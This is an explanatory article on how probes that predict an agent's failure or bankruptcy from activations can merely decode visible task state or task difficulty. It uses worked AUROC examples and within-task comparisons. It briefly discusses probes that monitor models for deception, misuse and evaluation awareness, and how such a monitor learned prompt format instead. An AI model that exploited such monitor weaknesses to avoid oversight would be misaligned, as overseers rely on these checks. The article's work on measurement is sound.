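# When a probe for an agent's outcome reads the visible state instead: confounding in sequential decision tasks

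## How a probe for an outcome can end up reading the state of the task

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model that predicts a chosen property from the internal activations of a neural network. Researchers in natural language processing began using probes around 2015, mainly to find out whether the vectors inside their systems carried grammatical information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the promises and shortcomings of the work that followed. Probes have since been applied to a wider range of properties. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) lists probes for truthfulness, deception and high-stakes conversations, and notes that some probes now monitor for misuse in production.

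Some newer probes predict the outcome of a task, such as whether an agent will go bankrupt, run out of tokens or fail. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly picks an action and receives the result as text. At every step, the log shows the state of the task, including how much money remains or how many steps have passed. These quantities help predict the outcome. They also affect the model's activations, because the model has just processed the text that contains them. A probe can therefore predict bankruptcy fairly well by recovering the balance, which is already in the log.

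### Training and scoring a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state at that layer and token. The name makes this internal vector easy to confuse with a state variable, which is a visible property of the task, such as the balance or the step count.

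To train an outcome probe, researchers let the model work through many runs, save the hidden state at a fixed place in each, and label it with what eventually happened. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, took the hidden state at the last token of the action an agent had just written, and labelled it with whether the episode later failed. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a probability:

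p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training changes only the weights w and the constant b; the language model stays frozen. Ruan and colleagues divided their episodes into folds, fitted the probe on all folds but one and scored the one left out, repeating this for each fold. They put all attempts at a task in the same fold, so no probe scored a task it had trained on. This rules out memorising tasks, but a probe can still pick up general signs of a hard task or a nearly empty account.

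The usual score for a yes-or-no outcome is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take every possible pair of one run that failed and one that succeeded, and count how often the probe gives the failed run the higher score, with half a point for a tie. The resulting share is the AUROC: 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking. For a numerical outcome, such as the final balance, researchers report R-squared:

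R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average. R² can be negative on new data.

Researchers hope that outcome probes can give early warning of failure. An agent that has misunderstood its task may go on using tokens for many rounds before it fails. If a probe could forecast the failure, the operator could stop the run, call in a person or change the agent's strategy. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) have these uses in mind in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. A probe also needs little extra compute, since it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. Some researchers also hope that a probe that succeeds early might reveal an estimate of the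 agent's prospects inside the network, before its behaviour shows any sign of trouble. The probe's success doesn't justify these hopes if it has only recovered a number from the prompt.

### The confound

The prompt includes the state variable S, so the hidden state h encodes it. S also affects the outcome Y, because an agent with little money left goes bankrupt more often. S is therefore a confounder, a variable linked to both h and Y, and it produces an association between them even if h encodes nothing else of interest.

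In a simple linear model, the two sources of association add up. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019), a paper on diagnostic software for mobile phones, writes the covariance between the inputs X and the label Y as θ_XY + θ_XA·θ_YA, where θ_XY is the direct link and θ_XA·θ_YA is the link through the confounder A. If θ_XY is zero but θ_XA is 0.8 and θ_YA is 0.5, the covariance is still 0.4, and a classifier trained to predict Y will use all of it.

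Training a probe to predict an outcome does not favor a representation of the outcome over features of the task state that correlate with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrated this with representations that did not contain the concept of interest. The probe still beat chance whenever a correlated feature was present, and its accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation.

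A probe can respond almost entirely to a confound instead of its intended target. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a language model is processing a test question or a request from an ordinary user. Test questions usually come in rigid formats such as multiple choice, and user requests do not. A probe trained on that contrast had learned to detect the format. It labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests, but it also labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in benchmark format, and it recognised none of the test items written in conversational form.

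Tasks with many steps are especially prone to this confounding, because their state variables change during a run and the chance of failure changes with them. In the slot-machine games of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), for example, the ratio of bet to balance rises as a game goes on. Pooling early and late steps in one data set further strengthens the association between the state S and the outcome Y.

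### A worked example

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 decision points from a gambling task. Of the 500 with a low balance, 300 (60%) end in bankruptcy and 200 do not. Of the 500 with a high balance, 50 (10%) end in bankruptcy and 450 do not. Pairing each point that ends in bankruptcy with each point that does not gives 350 × 650 = 227,500 pairs.

A probe that decodes only "low balance" gives every low-balance point the same high score and every high-balance point the same low score.

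| Bankrupt point | Solvent point | Number of pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low balance | high balance | 300 × 450 = 135,000 | 1 | 135,000 |
| low balance | low balance | 300 × 200 = 60,000 | 0.5 | 30,000 |
| high balance | high balance | 50 × 450 = 22,500 | 0.5 | 11,250 |
| high balance | low balance | 50 × 200 = 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The total credit is 176,250, so the pooled AUROC, computed over all the points together, is 176,250 / 227,500, or about 0.775. Many researchers would take that as evidence of a useful signal. Inside the low-balance group, however, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 30,000 / 60,000 = 0.5. The high-balance group also gives 11,250 / 22,500 = 0.5. Among agents with the same balance, the probe does not separate those who will go bankrupt from those who will not.

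The pooled AUROC is a weighted average over two kinds of pair. Pairs from the same balance group make up 82,500 of the 227,500, or 36%, and the probe scores 0.5 on them. On the other 64%, which cross the groups, it scores 135,000 / 145,000, or about 0.93. A different probe that scored 0.775 on both kinds of pair would have the same pooled AUROC but be far more interesting, because it could rank agents whose balances match. More variety in the data would not help the pooled AUROC distinguish the two probes, because with 100 equal groups instead of two, only about one pair in a hundred would compare agents from the same group.

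R² has the same weakness. If the probe predicts 0.6 at low balance and 0.1 at high balance, which are the best predictions possible from the balance group alone, its R² is 0.0625 / 0.2275, or about 0.27, over all 1,000 points but zero within either group.

Low balance does forecast bankruptcy, so the balance probe might be useful to a casino that could not see its customers' accounts. The problem arises when a researcher who already has the balance in the log presents the probe's 0.775 as evidence of something else in the network.

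### What "beyond the state" can mean

When a language model is about to sample its next token, its activations hold no information about the outcome that the visible history lacks, because the model computes them from the text it has received so far. Chance enters only afterwards, when the sampling software draws a token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states in its formal set-up that the hidden state at a position in such a model depends only on the tokens up to that position.

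Write X for the whole history, so that h = g(X) for some fixed function g. Then

P(Y = 1 | X, h) = P(Y = 1 | X)

Once X is known, h adds no information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves the corresponding result for linguistic probes, that a model's representation of a sentence cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does.

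If two games reach round five through exactly the same words, bets and results, their hidden states are the same, so the probe gives both the same score. If one agent later goes bankrupt and the other does not, the difference came from later draws, and no probe at round five could have predicted it. The best possible probe outputs the chance of bankruptcy given that history.

The identity holds except for rounding error in the hardware. Khatri found that a probe's verdict changed in 0.076% of cases when the same prompt ran under a different batch size or numerical precision. At full 32-bit precision, with only the batch size varied, no verdict changed in 201,960 evaluations. Rounding has a larger effect when it changes which token the model generates, but the two runs then have different histories.

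In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. In principle, then, everything in the prompt, including the balance, can be recovered from the hidden state, but the theorem doesn't show how easily a simple probe can do so.

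"Information beyond the state" can only mean information beyond a chosen summary of the history, S. If S is the balance alone, a probe may add information by picking up the round number or a run of losses, but it may add nothing if S already includes those. A claim that a probe finds information beyond the state is therefore incomplete unless it specifies S.

The kind of predictor applied to that summary also matters. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue for measuring usable information, meaning what a given family of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract. A network can make information more usable by computing on its input, even though it adds no new information. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes on models playing simple games and compared them with a linear predictor given the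 raw game information from the prompt. The raw predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves. On the game's equilibrium, a nonlinear function of the payoffs, the raw predictor stayed near chance and the probe did better, so the model had done some of the computing. A more flexible predictor given the same raw numbers could narrow such a gap, so a weak baseline can exaggerate a probe's advantage.

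### Decodable, additional, used

Papers on outcome probes sometimes conflate claims that need different evidence. The weakest claim is that a probe can recover the state S from the activations h. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this for an agent moving through a grid in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They recovered a coarse map from the agent's activations that included the positions of the agent and the goal, but they needed a nonlinear probe to do so. Such findings mean that any outcome probe on the same activations could be reading the state, but they don't show whether the activations help to predict failure.

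A stronger claim is that the probe adds to the state. Subtracting the score of a predictor based on S from the score of a probe based on h does not settle this, because each may capture a different part of the outcome. A probe that scored below the balance could still carry news about agents with equal balances. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the baseline and the activations together, train another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations, and take the difference:

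Perf([S; h]) − Perf([S; 0])

For the balance probe in the worked example the difference is zero.

Showing that a probe can read information from a model does not show that the model uses it, which is a causal claim. Belinkov lists this gap among the main limitations of probing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested it by training models on tasks that either did or did not require a grammatical property, and the probes scored about equally well in both cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and following them with interventions on the activations. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed their models' hidden states towards a particular belief about the opponent, the models' actions responded only weakly, although acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games.

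Interventions can also give positive results. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) let a model reason step by step, copied single hidden states from that reasoning into a run where the same model had to answer immediately, and recorded which states led to the right answer. They then rotated the hidden state of the direct run towards a direction built from the successful states for the same question. Average accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model rose from 46% to 85%. This is causal evidence for a narrow claim, because the directions were built from states selected using the correct answer, and an average direction for a whole task left accuracy at 46%.

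An outcome probe can provide information about the outcome beyond what the visible state gives, without showing that the agent uses that information. The added information would be enough for early warning.

### The baseline and the three remedies

A **state-only baseline** is a predictor fitted to the same label and on the same folds as the probe, but using the visible state variables instead of activations. In the worked example it scores 0.775, so a probe score of 0.775 is no evidence that the activations contain information about the outcome beyond the visible state. The baseline should predict as well as the visible data allow, which may require a nonlinear model and several state variables.

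A **matched control** restricts the comparison to cases that agree on the confounder, though they may still differ in other ways. The researcher can pair cases with equal balances, compute the AUROC separately within strata, or, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues do, run the same task many times with the same model and compute the AUROC from pairs of runs within each task (the within-task AUROC). Researchers can also match cases when they build the data set. Devbunova sampled user prompts so that their lengths followed the same distribution as those of the test questions, and then included every combination of format and purpose. A probe trained on this data mislabelled 7.2% of the reformatted requests, down from 94.5%.

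A **first-step restriction** limits the probe's training and testing to the first decision, when every run has the same starting balance and a step count of zero. This removes the differences that build up during a run but not the differences between tasks, since a hard task is hard from the beginning. Before the first token of the first action, repeated runs of one task have identical histories, so any probe gives them the same score and the within-task AUROC is 0.5. After the action, the scores can differ.

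**Residualisation** predicts something from the state variable and keeps only what the prediction misses. It comes in two forms:

Y_res = Y − Ŷ(S)  or  h_res = h − ĥ(S)

Ŷ(S) predicts the outcome from the state, and ĥ(S) predicts each entry of the hidden state from the same information. The researcher fits both predictions on the training folds, then trains the probe on the residual. In the worked example, Ŷ(S) is 0.6 at low balance and 0.1 at high balance, so a bankruptcy has a residual of 0.4 at low balance and 0.9 at high balance. The residuals average zero in each group, and the balance probe's R² on them is zero. Converting the residuals to binary labels by their sign would restore the original labels and the confound.

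Brain researchers have long residualised their inputs. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* regressed eight properties of the displayed images out of every magnetic sensor's signal before decoding. Linear regression removes only the linear trace of S, so a flexible probe may still find the rest. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, which compared regression with balanced sampling, offers a check that can be run after the correction, which is to test whether the data still predict the confounder and whether the confounder alone predicts the label. All of these adjustments are harder to interpret when the agent's own choices have shaped the state.

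### Why shuffled labels miss the confound

Many probing papers shuffle the labels at random, retrain the probe, and repeat this many times to see whether the real score beats the shuffled ones. This check tests whether the probe does better than luck, but not whether it reads the outcome or the visible state. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ran it 200 times per layer on a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. The comparison with luck is needed there because a probe with so many inputs can fit its training data perfectly even when the labels mean nothing.

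Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a related check for grammar probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was little evidence about the representation.

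Label shuffling and random-label controls both measure how well a probe can do when activations and labels have no real relation, so neither rules out the balance confound, which is a real relation. Shuffling the 350 bankruptcies over all 1,000 points puts about 175 in each balance group. Balance then no longer predicts the label, and the probe's score drops to around 0.5, rarely differing from it by more than 0.05. The score on the true labels, 0.775, is higher than practically every shuffled score. The probe passes because shuffling removes the link between the state S and the outcome Y along with every other link to Y. A random-label control removes that link too, so a simple probe that reads the balance will look highly selective. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that a representation encodes the outcome, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability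 research, treats it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

Shuffling the labels only among points with the same balance works better because it controls for the confounder. The low-balance group still has 300 bankruptcies and the high-balance group still has 50. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can still score 0.775 by decoding balance, so the real probe's advantage over it is correctly zero.

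Mehrafarin and Konstas used this method on their reasoning chains. They trained a probe to predict which hidden states would lead to the right answer when copied. States early in a chain succeed more often than late ones, so the probe might have been reading position. To test this, they shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. On the Llama model, the shuffled version reached an average AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the real probe, so position explains little of the result. Question difficulty could still explain it, because the shuffle also moved labels between questions, and a probe that could detect easy questions would also outperform the shuffled version.

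*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes that try to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training. It concludes that a control needs both a random-label task and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the classes. For an outcome probe, the equivalent of that classifier is the state-only baseline.

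## Predicting an agent's failure from its first round

Ruan and colleagues provide a good example of first-step restriction, although they did not set out to control for the state of the task. They trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds of a run so that they could stop failing agents early and save tokens. A round is one action by the agent and the environment's reply. The first-round probe predicted failure well in some settings, with an AUROC as high as 0.86. At that point no run had used more rounds or made more errors than another, so these differences cannot explain the score, although task difficulty still can.

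### The experiment

The agents worked in two text environments. In TextCraft, an agent has to make a target item by following recipes with several steps. In WebShop, it searches an online shop, clicks on products and options, and buys an item that matches a request. Ruan and colleagues tested each of three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 TextCraft tasks eight times each and 200 WebShop tasks four times each, which gave 800 runs per model in each environment. They limited runs to 20 rounds in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop.

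Each probe's input was the hidden state just after the agent had written its action, taken from one layer fixed in advance for each model. The probe for a given round used only runs that had not yet ended.

In TextCraft, the probe's first-round AUROC was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. Outcomes in WebShop were harder to predict at the start. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC there was 0.591 in round 1, rose to 0.896 by round 3 and later passed 0.92. For Llama on WebShop, the probe stayed near chance for the first two rounds.

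Ruan and colleagues then used the probes to stop runs early. Their system checks a run at each of the first six rounds and ends it if the failure score is above that round's threshold. They chose the thresholds to meet a target for recall, the share of eventually successful runs that the system lets finish. The table compares the share of generated tokens saved at 90% recall with the share saved by checking only once, at the best single round.

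| Environment | Model | Saved with six checks | Saved with one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% |

These savings depend on all six rounds, so they are weak evidence about the first round. Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop has the second-largest saving in the table but a first-round AUROC of only 0.591.

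As a stress test, Ruan and colleagues added ALFWorld, a simulated household in text, with 477 runs per model on 120 tasks from six families. The early AUROC was fairly good, at 0.815 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.764 for Qwen3-1.7B, but at the 90% target the system saved only 19.7% and 4.3% of tokens, respectively. Qwen3-1.7B had succeeded in just 106 of its 477 runs, which left few successes for setting thresholds, so the system let nearly every run continue, as its designers intended.

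### The comparison with visible behaviour

Ruan and colleagues also trained a scorer that used no activations. It had five inputs: the average log-probability of the tokens in the current action, the same average over earlier rounds, the number of tokens generated, the length of the preceding text, and the number of earlier rounds in which the environment's reply included words such as "error" or "invalid". This scorer was barely better than chance in the first round and became useful only around rounds 3 and 4, when more than a third of the runs had already ended.

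At a 95% recall target, the activation probe saved 42.2% of tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, while the behavioural scorer saved 24.8%. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the probe saved 41.6% and the scorer 9.9%. Adding the five behavioural inputs to the probe did not improve it.

The activations clearly contain more than these five numbers, but in the first round the behavioural scorer also leaves out much of what is visible. Two of its inputs are empty because they describe earlier rounds, and it doesn't use the words of the task or the action, though both are in the log. A person could see a long chain of recipes in a TextCraft task and expect a small model to fail, but the scorer could detect that difficulty only indirectly, for example through the length of the prompt. Its weak performance is therefore little reason to think that the probe has found something an observer of the text would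 miss.

### What the first round removes

At the first decision, every run has the same step count, number of past errors and number of tokens used in earlier rounds. In a gambling task where all agents start with $100, the balance is also the same. A predictor given only these quantities therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Variables that only build up during a run are still at their starting values in the first round, so restricting the analysis to that round matches agents on them exactly. The researcher does not have to choose how finely to group balances, assume that their effect is linear, as regression often does, or list every such variable. The probe's first-round score of 0.86 in TextCraft therefore cannot come from detecting that some agents have been struggling for longer.

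The argument depends on equal starting points. If some agents start with $50 and others with $200, or if some prompts announce a limit of 10 rounds and others 20, the first hidden state encodes that difference and the outcome probably depends on it. The researcher then has to give every run the same endowment and round limit, or compare only runs that share them. Differences in the wording of the instructions cause the same problem. For instance, Ruan and colleagues gave Llama a stricter format instruction on WebShop. This does no harm as long as they analyse those runs separately, but pooling them with the others would give a probe an easy cue.

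### Task difficulty remains

Task difficulty remains a confounder even when all runs of a task are in the same fold, because a probe can learn features that hard tasks share and use them to identify new hard tasks.

Several studies have predicted success on new tasks without seeing any attempt at them. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimated the difficulty of unseen coding tasks from their descriptions, reference solutions, tests and code repositories. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted which attempts would succeed with an AUROC of 0.841. They reached 0.786 with the problem statement alone.

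Part of that score reflects differences between agents, since a baseline using only each agent's average success rate scored 0.718. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) examines this problem across 17 agent benchmarks. Assigning the same difficulty to every task still gave an AUROC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. The paper therefore uses a stricter measure, the rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty within each benchmark, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. The correlation was 0.399 for new tasks from benchmarks used in training and 0.225 for benchmarks not used in training, so the difficulty predictions carry over to new tasks only moderately.

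Each of Ruan and colleagues' probes covered a single model, so differences between agents cannot have raised its score. The probe also used the model's activations, which may reveal difficulty better than a description does. In the closest comparison, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any output, and tested them on held-out mathematics and coding problems. The probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. When the probes predicted a yes-or-no outcome, most AUROCs were above 0.7. The highest, 0.91, was for a 3-billion-parameter coding model, and a linear model given only weighted word counts from the problem reached 0.86 on the same data.

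Those probes could not have detected how an attempt was going, because no attempt had begun. Their scores cover the range that Ruan and colleagues found in the first round. The tasks differ, so this does not prove that the TextCraft probe reads difficulty, but a score of 0.86 is well within the range that difficulty can produce.

Ruan and colleagues note that their test tasks come from the same distribution as their training tasks, and they suggest holding out whole categories next. That would be a harder test of transfer, but it still would not separate information about the run from information about the task's difficulty, because some of the difficulty signal carries over even to a different benchmark.

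The repeated runs allow a better test, which compares failures with successes on the same task. Ruan and colleagues do not report this within-task AUROC or a baseline that knows only the task, though their design would allow both. The pooled score cannot replace them because, with 100 tasks, at most 1% of its pairs compare two runs of the same task. The probe could be anywhere from chance to perfect on those pairs and still reach 0.86 overall, with its required score on the remaining pairs changing only from about 0.864 to 0.859.

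There would also be enough data to detect a strong signal. If 40 of the TextCraft tasks had each produced four failures and four successes, they would supply 640 within-task pairs. A probe with no information about the run would then usually score within 0.07 of chance.

Later work gives some reason to expect a low within-task score. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues placed probes at the same point, the last token the agent had written, and found average within-task scores of about 0.51 over the first ten turns of coding tasks. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a similar result in reasoning models, where the score at the fourth token fell from 0.849 when problems were pooled to 0.496 within problems. Neither study tested TextCraft or WebShop, so the question remains open for those environments.

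If the probe detects task difficulty, it can save tokens, because stopping runs of hard tasks avoids long failures. But it would give similar scores to every new attempt at the same task, so restarting a stopped run would achieve little, and the operator would do better to use the tokens on another task. The recall target also covers all tasks together, so a system that loses 10% of successes overall may lose most of the successes on hard tasks and almost none on easy ones.

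### Before or after the action

Ruan and colleagues apply their probe after the agent has written its first action but before the environment replies. The probe therefore cannot use feedback, but it can use the action itself, which may already contain a visible mistake, such as a command in the wrong format or a search for the wrong product.

A simple model separates the two contributions. Let q(t) be the agent's chance of failing task t, and q(t, a) its chance of failing once it has written first action a. Then

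q(t, a) = q(t) + d(t, a)

where d(t, a) is the change in risk due to that action, and averages zero over the actions the agent might write. If all runs of a task start from the same prompt, a probe placed just before the action has only t to go on, whereas a probe placed after it has both t and a.

Suppose an agent fails a task half the time. Its first action is good in half of the runs, of which 20% fail, and bad in the other half, of which 80% fail. A probe that reads only the prompt has a within-task AUROC of 0.5, but one that detects the bad action has an AUROC of 0.8.

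A high score after the action still would not show that the activations reveal more than the text. Testing that requires a baseline that reads the task and the action. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for later in a run, with small language models fine-tuned to predict failure from a coding agent's step count and last three actions and replies. At its first check, after five tool steps, the main monitor had an AUROC of 0.642 on one benchmark and 0.645 on another. Visible text thus gives some early warning, but these figures also pool different tasks, and coding agents differ too much from TextCraft agents to compare the figures directly with 0.86.

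Other researchers take the reading before the action. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, took it at the last token of the history so far, which ends with the environment's latest reply. In one of their environments, the agent's first response was always "OK", so they began their analysis at the second step.

Activations read before an agent writes its action can still encode the action it plans to take. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) probed two reasoning models just before the first generated token to predict whether they would call an external tool. The AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Shifting the activations along the direction that separated the two choices changed up to 79% of decisions in one setting, so the direction had a causal effect on the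 choice.

A probe for failure at that point could therefore detect a bad plan. But the model has computed the plan from the prompt alone, so the plan's representation is the same in every run of the task, and for prediction it counts as part of the task's difficulty. The most informative design would take both readings from the same runs and train a probe on each, using the same folds. Any improvement in prediction from the first reading to the second would be due to the action.

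### What a first-round probe cannot see

Each run supplies only one first-round decision, so restricting the probe to the first round left Ruan and colleagues with 800 examples per pairing of model and environment. Pooling six rounds would have given them up to 4,800. The 800 examples are also not independent. In TextCraft, the probe can learn what makes a task hard from only 100 different tasks, fewer than the number of entries in a typical hidden state.

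A more serious problem is that some tendencies to fail appear only after something has gone wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added it. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

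To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Long histories reduced accuracy even without errors, but the errors reduced it further. Past errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

At the first turn there are no past errors, so a probe has no examples of how the model reacts to them. Similarly, an agent that later chases its losses in a gambling task has not lost anything at the first bet. Even if a first-round probe performs at chance, later activations may therefore still contain useful information about the outcome.

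A positive result from round 1 does not carry over to later rounds either. The hidden state in round 5 reflects a longer text, so weights fitted in round 1 may not suit it. This is one reason to train a new probe for each round, as Ruan and colleagues did. But the new probe has the original confound, because by round 3 on WebShop the history shows which pages the agent has reached and what errors it has made. The rise from 0.591 to 0.896 could come from that visible progress, from something less visible in the activations, or from both.

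### The runs that are left

Runs that end early also drop out of later rounds, and they are not a random sample, because an agent may finish quickly when the task is easy or when it makes a fatal mistake. A probe's AUROC can change between rounds for this reason alone.

Suppose a probe detects only task difficulty, and there are 800 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones. Suppose also that 300 of the successful runs on easy tasks finish before round 3.

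| | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks: failures / successes | 40 / 360 | 40 / 60 |
| Hard tasks: failures / successes | 280 / 120 | 280 / 120 |
| AUROC of the difficulty probe | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The probe gives every remaining run the same score as before, yet its AUROC falls by 0.21. Selection can also raise the AUROC, which would reach 0.96 if the runs that ended early were instead 30 failures on easy tasks and 100 successes on hard ones. An AUROC that rises over the rounds therefore does not by itself show that the agent's activations become more informative. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the problem is probably larger for TextCraft, where runs often end early, than for WebShop, where they last longer.

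One way to keep the loss of short runs from affecting the comparison is to score the same runs at every checkpoint. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this with 63,657 coding runs that all reached at least ten turns, using predictors based on each run's visible record. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, an increase that the loss of short runs cannot explain. The result applies only to runs that last at least ten turns, and a monitor cannot identify those runs at the first turn.

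## Predicting failure when a coding agent repeats the same task

Ruan and colleagues ran every task several times but scored their first-round probes only with all tasks pooled. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used other datasets, in which the same agent attempts the same task repeatedly, to measure how well various predictors separate failed attempts at a task from successful attempts at the same task.

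The paper illustrates the problem with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both from the web framework Django. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second only once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9, without looking at any of the runs. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18, both runs are from the same task, so their scores tie. In the remaining pair, the failure is on the easy task and the success is on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.900, but within either task it is 0.500.

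### Splitting the pooled AUROC

As in the gambling example, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average over two kinds of pair. If w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at one task by one model, then

A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

A model that fails a task P times and solves it N times supplies P × N same-task pairs. Summing over all combinations of model and task gives

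w = Σ(P × N) / (ΣP × ΣN)

In the Django example, w is 18/100 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.900, as before.

Medical statisticians have long made the same distinction for patients from several hospitals. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (2014) that comparing patients within a hospital matters most when a risk model helps decide which of that hospital's patients to treat. An operator deciding whether to stop a run is in a similar position, because the task is already given.

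Same-task pairs still have some influence on the pooled score when there are only two tasks, but that influence shrinks quickly as tasks are added. Tasks that an agent always solves or always fails reduce w further because they contribute no same-task pairs.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 0.00025 |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 0.00003 |
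| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks in ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 0.00009 |
| Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.00068 |

In each collection, more than 99.9% of the pairs compare different tasks or different models. Even in the Laguna runs, where w is largest, improving a predictor from chance to perfect within tasks would raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003 if nothing else changed. The pooled score therefore barely reflects within-task prediction, which is the ability a monitor of running agents needs.

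### A score that never sees the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call the predictor in the Django example a difficulty oracle. It scores each run by how often the same model fails on that task. On the SWE-agent runs, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.500. It is useful only for comparison, because nobody knows the failure rate of a new task in advance.

For the pooled score, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues computed each run's failure rate from the other attempts, so that a run's outcome could not help predict itself. Doing this within tasks would distort the score. On the easier Django task, the one failed run would score 0, because all nine other attempts succeeded, while each successful run would score 1/9, so the failure would rank below every success. Bulut shows that this happens on every task with mixed outcomes, so the within-task AUROC would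 be 0 purely because of the arithmetic. Within tasks, they therefore used the plain average over all attempts, which makes every pair a tie.

Predictors that used only information an operator would have before a run did worse than the oracle but better than some predictors trained on the run itself. LiveClawBench's domain and difficulty-tier labels alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Predictors trained on the early turns of each run reached 0.73 to 0.75 pooled, but only 0.498 to 0.542 within tasks. A researcher comparing pooled scores would prefer the labels, even though they cannot distinguish two attempts at the same task.

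In the same collection, predicting failure from the failure rate of a task's other attempts gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Features of the complete run alone gave 0.726. Adding them to the failure rate raised the AUROC to 0.923, so most of their predictive information was already in the task's history.

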